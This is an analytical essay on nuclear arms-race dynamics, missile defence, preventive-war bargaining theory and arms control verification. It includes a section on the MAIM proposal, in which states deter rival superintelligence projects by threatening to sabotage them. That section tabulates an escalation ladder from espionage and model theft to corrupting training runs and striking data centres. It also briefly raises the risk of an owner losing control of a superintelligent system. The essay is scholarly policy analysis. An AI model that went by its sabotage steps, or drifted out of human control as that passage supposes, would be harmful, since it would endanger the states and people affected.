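Richardson's arms-race model counts weapons but ignores sensors and interceptors, which may be what the other side is reacting to. It has no point at which a state decides it has enough. It also leaves out forecasts, which planners respond to because a submarine ordered today has to survive the sensors of the 2040s. The model covers only two states, whereas India watches China while Pakistan watches India. Richardson himself thought the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

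It is also hard to test, because two states that ignore each other, with k and l at zero and g and h at 40, would also go from 100 weapons to about 200. Two arsenals rising together are therefore weak evidence that either state is reacting to the other.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence of the United States against every kind of missile attack, including by Russia and China. The Pentagon did not publish a design, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of its own system that would roughly fit the order. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, about 60 percent of it for interceptors in orbit.

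The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that this layer could engage only ten targets at once, which works out to 780 interceptors and about $72 billion for each missile in a simultaneous launch. If the cost rose in proportion, a rival that added one missile could force the United States to spend another $72 billion, far more than any missile costs. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), drag from the upper atmosphere could bring the interceptors down within about five years, so the United States might have to replace some 1,500 a year. At the same ratio, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could engage about 128 missiles at once, which might be enough against what remained of a force after a first strike, but not against an intact Russian one.

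General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome missile defence programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of it. The Pentagon has refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the CBO doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost, and he credited it with admitting this.

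In September 2026 Guetlein described a more modest first aim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon wants to combine existing systems by 2028 to defend against a small state's missiles or a surprise attack on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology. Congress has provided $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors, and twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests by August. But flight tests start only in 2027, and the Pentagon has not committed to building the constellation.

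The first stage should worry Russia and China very little. The second is harder to dismiss because they must now choose the missiles they will rely on in 2035, and they may be responding to a system that the United States never builds.

AI is a small part of the reason for Golden Dome. Software would help it combine sensor readings and pick out decoys, but the technologies Guetlein named for the second stage were directed energy, quantum technology, and new sensors and communications. The programme began with a presidential order and a long-standing American wish to be safe from missiles. It also responds to a real threat from Russian and Chinese weapons, some of which those countries designed to get past earlier American defences.

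### China's arsenal

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate how many warheads are available to each nuclear-armed state. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 |
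|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 |

China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but about a sixth as many warheads as the United States. It has put missiles in only some of its new silos. Those missiles probably carry one warhead each, although China has had the technology for multiple warheads since the early 1980s and first deployed them in 2014.

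China's choice to spread single-warhead missiles over many silos suggests that American missiles and the sensors that guide them have influenced the silo programme more than missile defence has. If interception were Beijing's main concern, putting several warheads on each missile would be a cheap way to overwhelm defences. Single warheads in many silos make more sense against a counterforce attack, because the attacker must use at least one warhead to destroy each missile. This evidence is not conclusive, since China may add warheads later and could use decoys against interceptors.

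Beijing planned its build-up in 2015–16, so AI cannot be the reason for its scale, though it may influence where the build-up stops. If Chinese planners come to believe that software can track their mobile launchers, the calculation that gave 100, 200 and 400 warheads would apply to them. Prestige is probably also a motive, since China is developing new submarines and bombers alongside its silos.

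China's build-up has already affected arms control between the United States and Russia. Perry World House names American worry about China's arsenal, along with the war in Ukraine, as a main obstacle to extending New START, which limited American and Russian long-range forces until it expired. The United States has about 800 warheads for its land-based missiles and keeps half of them in storage, so it could respond to China by loading the stored warheads onto its old missiles. Russia would then face a larger American force too, even though the increase was a response to China.

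### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Two Russian weapons are designed to go around missile defences instead of overwhelming them. Burevestnik is a cruise missile whose nuclear engine gives it an almost unlimited range at low altitude. Russia said it flew the missile 14,000 km in about 15 hours in October 2025 and tested Poseidon, its nuclear-armed torpedo, the same month. Kristensen and Korda think Burevestnik is probably still several years from deployment after a number of catastrophic failures. They say the first submarine designed to carry Poseidon, the Khabarovsk, may enter service in late 2026.

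Vladimir Putin presented both weapons in March 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The designs fit that explanation. Interceptors built to hit warheads in space cannot stop a torpedo, and a missile that takes 15 hours to arrive is too slow for a surprise attack on silos but could still be used to retaliate.

American missile defence is the best explanation for the kind of weapon Russia chose, but it does not explain the size or urgency of the response well. Existing American interceptors could engage only about 11 warheads, and Russia has about 1,600 on deployed ballistic missiles. Moscow could be worried about a much larger future defence that has to stop only the warheads that survive an American first strike. It could also want bargaining chips or proof that Russian engineers can do what others cannot. A torpedo that crosses an ocean without a crew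 needs capable software, but Putin's stated reasons for the new weapons had nothing to do with AI.

The 2025 American executive order on missile defence calls for protection from cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones, so weapons built to avoid existing defences have become a reason to expand them. The French president also listed Russia's nuclear-powered missiles and torpedoes among the threats he cited when he enlarged France's nuclear arsenal.

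### When a protector becomes more or less believable

*Extended deterrence* is a promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The ally has to judge whether its protector would risk its own cities to keep that promise. Suppose the protector rates the harm of losing the ally at 10 and of losing its own cities at 100. It will fight only if it thinks the chance of losing those cities is below 10 percent. A missile defence that would halve the damage to them raises the limit to 20 percent, so the promise becomes easier to believe. If the enemy adds enough warheads to cancel the defence, the limit falls back to 10 percent.

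AI that helps the protector find enemy launchers adds to the effect of its missile defences, while AI that threatens its forces or command network reduces that effect. But defences that cover only the protector's territory may not reassure allies, who may suspect that a country safe behind them will care less about what happens to its allies.

The 10 in this example matters as much as the 100, and it depends on politics. In 2025 and 2026 the United States spent heavily to make itself less vulnerable, while its president's statements about NATO led many European allies to trust it less. Kristensen and Korda link those statements, and fear of Russia, to a series of new arrangements. Britain is buying 12 nuclear-capable F-35A aircraft to join NATO's sharing of American bombs. Polish officials have offered to host such bombs, and Sweden has begun talks with Paris and London. In July 2025 Britain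 and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces.

Outside Europe, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact in September 2025. Pakistan's defence minister suggested that his country's nuclear capability would be available to the Saudis, but also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar".

### France's larger arsenal

On 2 March 2026 Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads and stop publishing the figure (Macron 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). He attributed the increase to competitors' improving defences, the rise of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries and the risks of proliferation, and did not list AI among his reasons. He also said that Russia and China were building increasingly sophisticated defences for their territory, and that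 the United States was following the same logic with Golden Dome.

Macron denied that France was entering an arms race. In the French armed forces ministry's interview *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the minister, Catherine Vautrin, adds that France does not set the size of its arsenal by reference to other countries' nuclear or conventional capabilities. This is true in the sense that France has never tried to match Russia's numbers, and wants only to be sure of inflicting unacceptable damage. But the damage it can inflict depends on how many warheads get through, so France is reacting to other countries' interceptors. If defences that stopped 10 percent of its warheads came to stop 40 percent, France would need 435 warheads to do what 290 did before.

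CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026) accepts that 290 warheads might have been enough to deter France's adversaries, but argues that NATO members have learned to think about nuclear protection in American terms and expected reassurance to include a number. If so, some of the increase in France's arsenal is meant more to reassure Germany and Poland than to deter Russia.

The same speech introduced "forward deterrence", under which Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden can take part in French nuclear exercises and France may temporarily send them aircraft from its nuclear force. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, notes that France does not plan to station nuclear weapons abroad. The French president alone will decide on the use of French nuclear weapons. Macron refused to give a formal guarantee because it would lower the nuclear threshold and make France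 more predictable to its enemies. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, traces the underlying view that events abroad can affect France's vital interests to a 1972 government paper.

Scattering French nuclear aircraft across Europe, in what Macron compared to an archipelago, would make them harder to destroy in one attack. It would also give more conventional airfields a possible nuclear role. A Russian planner considering a strike on an air base in Poland might not know whether French nuclear aircraft were there.

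### South Korea and the review conference

South Korea has had the longest public argument about building its own bomb. North Korea has about 60 warheads and is testing missiles that could reach American cities, so Seoul faces the question that worried Western Europeans during the Cold War, which is whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend an ally. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that his country might acquire nuclear weapons if the threat grew. Three months later the United States offered South Korea a larger say in nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay within the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has also promised to keep to the treaty. Polls have repeatedly found that around seven in ten South Koreans favour a national nuclear force, though support tends to fall when pollsters mention sanctions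 or the loss of the American alliance.

Golden Dome's first stage matters more to South Korea than to any other ally. A defence that could reliably stop a few North Korean missiles would make the American promise to defend South Korea more believable. North Korea could respond by putting several warheads on each missile, and its newest large missiles, the Hwasong-19 and Hwasong-20, may be part of an effort to do so. If that effort succeeds, South Korea will again doubt the American promise.

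AI could also reduce South Korean interest in a nuclear bomb by improving the country's conventional alternative. Seoul already plans to find North Korean launchers and destroy them with conventional missiles before they fire, and better image analysis would help. But this kind of threat makes a small nuclear power loosen control over its nuclear weapons. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command.

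Under the NPT, in force since 1970, most members gave up nuclear weapons. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members review the treaty about every five years. The review conference that ended in May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, even after the chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House.

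The new build-ups make the nuclear powers' promise look weaker, but the record suggests caution in blaming them for the latest conference's failure. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 also failed, the first over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction and the second over Russian objections to language about an occupied Ukrainian nuclear power station. The treaty remains binding whether or not a conference agrees on a text, but a third failure in a row makes it harder to convince a country such as South Korea that restraint is a shared effort.

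### Whether arsenals respond to rivals at all

Sceptics think this way of explaining arsenals overstates the influence of rivals. Governments also buy weapons to replace old ones, and armed services defend their missions, companies want contracts, and legislators want jobs for their constituents. In Richardson's terms, they argue, g and h account for most of a build-up.

America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, will cost about 81 percent more than planned and arrive at least four years late. Kristensen and Korda note that Washington dismissed apparently workable and possibly far cheaper alternatives before approving it. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule. France's nuclear forces support a core network of 700 companies, and Vautrin says these firms need long-term visibility. Senator Jeff Merkley calls the Golden Dome missile defence plan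 "a massive giveaway to defense contractors" (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026).

Warhead numbers also look less like an arms race than headlines suggest. The world's usable stockpiles rose by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, but Russia accounts for 91 of them, largely because SIPRI revised its estimate of Russian short-range weapons. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40 or so. The clearest growth is in launchers, programmes and stated plans.

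Industrial interests and habit explain continuity in nuclear policy better than they explain change. France had an influential nuclear industry while it cut its stockpile from more than 540 warheads to about 290. China's leaders kept a small force for decades and then abandoned that policy. Something else must explain why each country changed course, and both governments cite their rivals' capabilities. Kristensen and Korda include lobbying and media hype among the causes of modernisation, but suggest that the most important may be each state's wish to keep a secure second-strike capability as rivals' offences and defences improve.

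The two explanations can also support each other. A laboratory or shipyard that wants to build a new weapon needs a threat to justify it, and a rival's AI programme is convenient because outsiders cannot measure how well it works. If officials cite AI in this way, arsenals could grow even if the technology never helps locate a missile launcher.

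## Why an expected AI lead can create pressure to attack early

A state that fears a rival's growing strength can build more weapons, or it can attack before the rival becomes too strong. Strategists call such an attack preventive war. It differs from the pre-emption that Schelling analysed, in which a government strikes because it thinks the enemy is about to. A government that starts a preventive war may be sure that the enemy is not about to attack, and worry only about the balance of power in five or ten years.

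### Why a promise of restraint may fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so in principle some settlement would always leave both states better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows why they may not reach it even if each knows the other's strength and aims perfectly. If one state is growing stronger, it would have to promise not to exploit its strength later, and nobody could enforce that promise. The declining state therefore attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914, for example, feared the growth of Russian power. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, without attacking either country, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back.

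Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 per period, such as control of a region. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6, war would reduce its payoff by 0.1 in every period from then on, and it values each period's payoff at 0.9 times the previous period's. A payoff of 1 per period is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. Fighting now is worth (0.6 − 0.1) × 10, or 5.0.

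If the declining state keeps the peace, the most it can get this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then. If its chance of winning will have fallen to 0.3, that is (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2.0, or 1.8 at today's value. Peace is worth at most 2.8, so the declining state fights. If its chance will fall only to 0.55, fighting later is worth 4.5, or 4.05 today. Peace is then worth up to 5.05, and it does not fight. In general, a state whose chance of winning will fall from p to q fights if

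p − δq > (1 − δ)(1 + c)

where δ is the value it puts on the next period relative to this one and c is the cost of war per period. With these numbers, it fights if q is below about 0.54.

Both states would do better with a deal than with a war. If war also costs the rising state 0.1 per period, a permanent 60–40 split would give the declining state 6.0 instead of 5.0 and the rising state 4.0 instead of 3.0. But once the balance has shifted, the declining state would accept 0.2 per period rather than fight, so the rising state would have no reason to keep giving it 0.6.

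The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by 0.05 per period for six periods, it would still end at 0.3, but fighting would never be better than the most the rising state could offer. Powell (2006) generalises this in *War as a Commitment Problem*: two states fight if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each state has taken what it could secure by fighting.

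The example assumes that the rising state concedes everything now and only the minimum later. In Powell's version of preventive war, the declining state makes the later offers, so it keeps what both sides save by avoiding war. It would then get 0.4 per period after its chance of winning had fallen to 0.3, and peace would be worth 4.6. It would still fight, but the later chance of winning below which it prefers war falls from 0.54 to about 0.34. So a small expected decline is enough to cause war only if the rising state will drive a very hard bargain later.

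The example also assumes that war settles the matter for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem. A defeated rival can recover and begin to rise again. The theory also does not explain every war. It implies that a rising state should keep the peace and wait, but Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were both weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

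### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Power could shift unusually fast if AI took over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and calculate that even a tenfold overall gain would compress a decade of progress into a year. The result might be superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its owner could use it to design weapons that dominated every other state, or could lose control of it and put every state in danger.

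They argue that rivals facing either prospect would disable the project before it was finished. A government that expects this has less reason to begin. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They also list possible attacks in order of escalation.

| Step | What the attacker does |
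|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and breaks into their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Steals the trained model, spoils training runs or makes chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deletes code, or attacks data centres and their power plants through computer networks |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or power plants with weapons |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI |

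They want governments to agree on the steps in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. Building them underground would take three to five times as long anyway.

The threat of sabotage has to deter a government that badly wants a lead. Suppose the government values success at 10 and a sabotaged project leaves it no worse off than not trying. Then any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If failure instead leaves it worse off by 1, sabotage has to work more than about 91 percent of the time to deter it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that Iskander Rehman and David Abecassis have both raised this problem. It replies that the threat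 is useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because the government must spend money and time on protection, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. That would slow a determined state, but it falls well short of the stalemate the original proposal describes.

### Red lines and hidden progress

The point at which AI research becomes intolerable to a rival is less clear than a nuclear explosion. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, lists a clear red line as one reason nuclear deterrence works. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, finds that the MAIM proposal falls short of standard conditions for deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that a state can convey a clear threat against a capability it cannot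 yet describe. She adds that a country may develop such a system long before its armed forces can use it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a definite red line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about ambiguity, but a blackout is obvious when it happens. AI already assists with AI research, and a company could reduce the human share of the work a little each month. Two governments watching the company might disagree by a year or more about when the research had become autonomous.

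Rivals might also fail to detect a breakthrough at all. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, assumes that other countries would keep a decisive breakthrough secret. Abecassis argues that recursive AI self-improvement could take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines.

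Poor intelligence could also lead a government to attack a harmless project. Suppose 5 percent of ambitious AI projects are close to a decisive lead, and spies correctly flag 80 percent of those but also flag 10 percent of the others. Only about 30 percent of the flagged projects would be close to a decisive lead. A government might even attack over a private company's work. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

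More openness would correct some of these mistakes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND and Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. She thinks fast and transparent progress might therefore be safer than slow progress. Miles Brundage replies there that speed itself is the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security.

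The commitment problem also supports Brundage's side. Openness helps if a state overestimates its rival's progress, but a faster shift in power is harder to settle by bargaining even when everyone sees it coming. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks transparency probably lowers the risk of war but could raise it if a state learns that its rival is further ahead than it thought. In Powell's account of 1939, Britain similarly made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war after it became confident that it could not satisfy him.

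### Copies, repairs and retaliation

Sabotage works best against an unfinished project. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings that are large, hot and hard to hide, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to other sites. An attacker with an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each of five sites has only a 59 percent chance of disabling all five. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that powerful states could also block the supply of chips for months or years. Even a stolen or hidden copy needs chips to run, so this would limit what its owner could do with it, though less so if the owner already had enough chips.

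An attack that destroys only hardware also leaves the owner able to rebuild, so it may only delay the shift in power. In the example, the declining state can insist on 0.5 per period while its chance of winning is 0.6, but on only 0.2 once that chance falls to 0.3. Preventing the fall permanently is worth 2.7 in present value, while delaying it by three periods is worth about 0.73. If the harm from retaliation and lost trade exceeds the value of the delay, the delay alone does not justify attacking. A state might still want the delay if it expected to catch up in the meantime.

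Bombing a data centre would mean attacking the territory of a state that may have nuclear weapons. That state would not know whether more strikes were coming. If the data centre also ran military software, the state's commanders could mistake the attack for an attempt to blind them before a larger war. Remote sites would spare civilians from the bombing, but a strike on a power plant could still cut off their electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore prefer cyberattacks and think physical ones are probably unnecessary.

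A different drawback of covert cyberattacks is that the victim may blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, since a government will hesitate to start a project that anyone might sabotage. That is true of deterring the project, but *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warns, in discussing AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, that uncertainty about the attacker raises the risk of escalation between great powers.

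An AI project disabled by an attack also cannot strike back, unlike a nuclear force that survives one. If two states are racing, the one that sabotages first may keep its own project and take away its rival's lead. Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack therefore applies to AI projects too. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the advantage of being first would turn the supposed stalemate into a race in which each side feels pressure to launch an unsafe system before the other does.

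Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming their proposal for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that agreed steps and inspections would make an existing temptation to attack less dangerous, and that the real aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance. They are right that a frightened government could attack without any such doctrine. But the proposal also encourages states to prepare cyberattacks, which usually means breaking into a rival's systems in advance. A government that discovers an intruder in its main AI laboratory may be unable to tell espionage from the start of sabotage. Smaller shifts in power also become worth preventing when each side would lose little in an attack. If neither side lost anything in the attack itself and it settled the matter, the declining state would attack if its later chance of winning were below about 0.56,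 even under Powell's more generous bargaining, where the threshold had been 0.34.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could turn a small lead into an enormous one before the other side reacted. Nobody has evidence from a real recursion. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also questions whether winning the race would let a country dominate the losers.

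Substantial doubt about whether the decline will happen may be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose the declining state in the example is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.6. It attacks only if it puts the probability of a fall above about 19 percent. Under Powell's version of the bargaining, the threshold rises to about 85 percent. A government that can wait for better information has another reason to delay an attack, unless it believes its last opportunity is passing.

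In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller warns that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack. Analysts disagree about how likely leaders are to act on such a fear. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of published opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

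### How nuclear weapons restrain a preventive attack

Nuclear weapons make preventive war far more dangerous for the attacker. Suppose an attack on the rising state leads to nuclear war with probability r, and the attacker would lose 100 in that war, ten times the value of the whole prize. Attacking is then worth 5 − 100r. Peace is worth at least 1 to the declining state, even if it gets everything now and nothing later, so it should not attack if r is above 4 percent.

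Nuclear weapons also limit what the declining state stands to lose. In the 2025 collection, Fearon argued that AGI would produce neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, so even a state with an overwhelming economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The lagging state might have to accept worse terms on trade or distant territory, but it would have much less reason to fear for its survival.

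This protection weakens if a government believes that AI will defeat its second strike. Its deterrent works today but might not in five years, so its nuclear weapons become a reason to act now. It may also think that domination would be worse than getting nothing. If it considers domination as bad as nuclear war, a 4 percent risk of nuclear war will not deter it. Small nuclear powers have more reason than large ones to fear losing their second strike.

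Threats of nuclear retaliation are also less believable against small attacks. Few governments would answer the sabotage of a training run with a nuclear strike, especially if they were unsure who had done it. Preventive sabotage is therefore much more plausible than preventive nuclear war, although a series of retaliations could escalate from sabotage to nuclear war.

The historical record of attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes is mixed. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which did involve attacks. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so those attacks are weak evidence of what a state would dare to do to the United States or China.

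### Assurances

Hendrycks and Khoja think an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure rivals such as Russia. Patell and Guest reply that such promises deserve more serious consideration. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it became able to.

One method is to penalize a broken promise. To prevent war in the example, the rising state would have to promise at least 0.44 per period after the shift, even though it could then get away with giving 0.2. Breaking the promise would gain it about 2.4 in total, so the penalty has to be larger than 2.4. If AI also made the prize ten times as valuable, the penalty would have to be above 24. A public commitment puts a government's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest call this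 incentive to break the promise the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a sincere president can leave office or acquire new ambitions once dominance is within reach.

Giving up some of the ability to dominate may be more reliable. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. The AI equivalent might be sharing chips or access to the best models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching processors to AI chips that could prove what the chips had done and restrict what they could do. Such devices might one day support guarantees about the balance of power or other states' sovereignty, but rivals would have to trust how the devices were designed and made,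 and be confident that nobody had a large stock of chips without them.

The state that fears falling behind can also protect itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled forces, regardless of who reaches AGI first. In the example, if such measures raised a state's later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.55, it would no longer have a reason to attack. But protection can alarm the other side. Mueller lists hardening and concealing AI facilities as ways to discourage attacks on them, while Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a rival could see fortified data centres as a bid for monopoly.

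Assurances need not be perfect, because rivals are also uncertain about other things, including whether they will fall behind. Suppose the rising state offers the whole prize now and promises half of it in each later period. If the declining state is certain that its chance of winning will fall to 30 percent unless it attacks now, it keeps the peace only if it thinks the promise is at least 81 percent likely to hold. That threshold drops to 63 percent if it thinks the fall has a 50 percent chance of happening, and to 26 percent if it thinks the chance is 25 percent. If the declining state expects to catch up eventually, the promise needs to last only until then.

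## How AI changes the monitoring of arms agreements

A promise to limit weapons is easier to believe if the other side can check it. AI can help by searching far more satellite images than human analysts can. But the same searches also reveal targets for attack, so a state may have more to fear from a monitor that uses AI. The United States and Russia now face this problem without the treaty that used to give each a close view of the other's nuclear forces.

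### How New START worked and ended

New START, in force from February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. NTI's *The End of New START* and Morić and Korda's *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025) describe several overlapping ways the two governments checked compliance with these limits.

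| Method | What it showed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections, up to 18 a year | Warheads on a chosen missile; whether a launcher was empty, converted or destroyed | Both sides halted them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never resumed |
| Data exchanges, twice a year | Numbers, types and locations of weapons | Russia stopped in February 2023, and the United States followed |
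| Notifications | Moves between bases, new launchers, changes of status | The same, although both still announced missile launches under a 1988 agreement |
| Flight data from up to five missile launches a year | How the missiles performed | Stopped in 2023 |
| A joint commission | Answers to complaints and technical questions | Meetings halted during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them |
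| National technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors | Bases, construction and large launchers | Still in use, but the treaty's ban on interfering with them has lapsed |

Inspectors checked warheads by arriving at a base at short notice and picking a missile. The host uncovered the missile's front section but kept a shroud over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the bumps under it. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. But the host had an hour to lock down the base after the inspectors named it, and American inspectors saw Russia use that hour to drive mobile launchers away.

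Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. For the next two years, the United States had to judge compliance from a distance. In January 2025 the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. But it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, and it could not confirm compliance with that limit for three years running. Satellite images can show the excavation for a new missile silo, but they can't show an extra warhead on an existing missile once the missile is back in its silo.

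Most of the monitoring had therefore ended before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Expiry removed the limits, the protection for satellites, and the legal basis for restarting inspections. Warheads are the main concern because both countries have missiles that carry fewer than they could. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines, though this would take many months because each submarine has to return to port.

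Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, the United States and Russia were not holding talks, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Donald Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller.

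### Enough transparency, but not too much

Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse the necessary monitoring because of a *transparency-security trade-off*, in which a monitor who can find banned weapons may also learn how to defeat the permitted ones. The paper treats the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, as incomplete because a state can remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections.

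Their model has two states, A and B, and A worries that B will arm. Each period runs as follows.

1. A either takes a costly action, such as an attack or a build-up of its own, or offers B terms.
2. B decides whether to admit monitors, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in arms. This costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success soon becomes obvious.
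4. If the investment has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher if B has admitted monitors.

Under a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it sees no cheating. The extra reward can be at most S, the amount the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Let G be how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment. Leaving out the discount between one period and the next, B keeps the deal if

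[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose S is 2, G is 6, k is 0.1 and λ is 0.25. B then expects to gain 1.4 by cheating. With a detection probability of 0.6, it also expects to lose 1.4, so 0.6 is the lowest probability that will deter it. If a new technology let B arm a little faster and raised λ to 0.3, A would need a detection probability of about 0.79.

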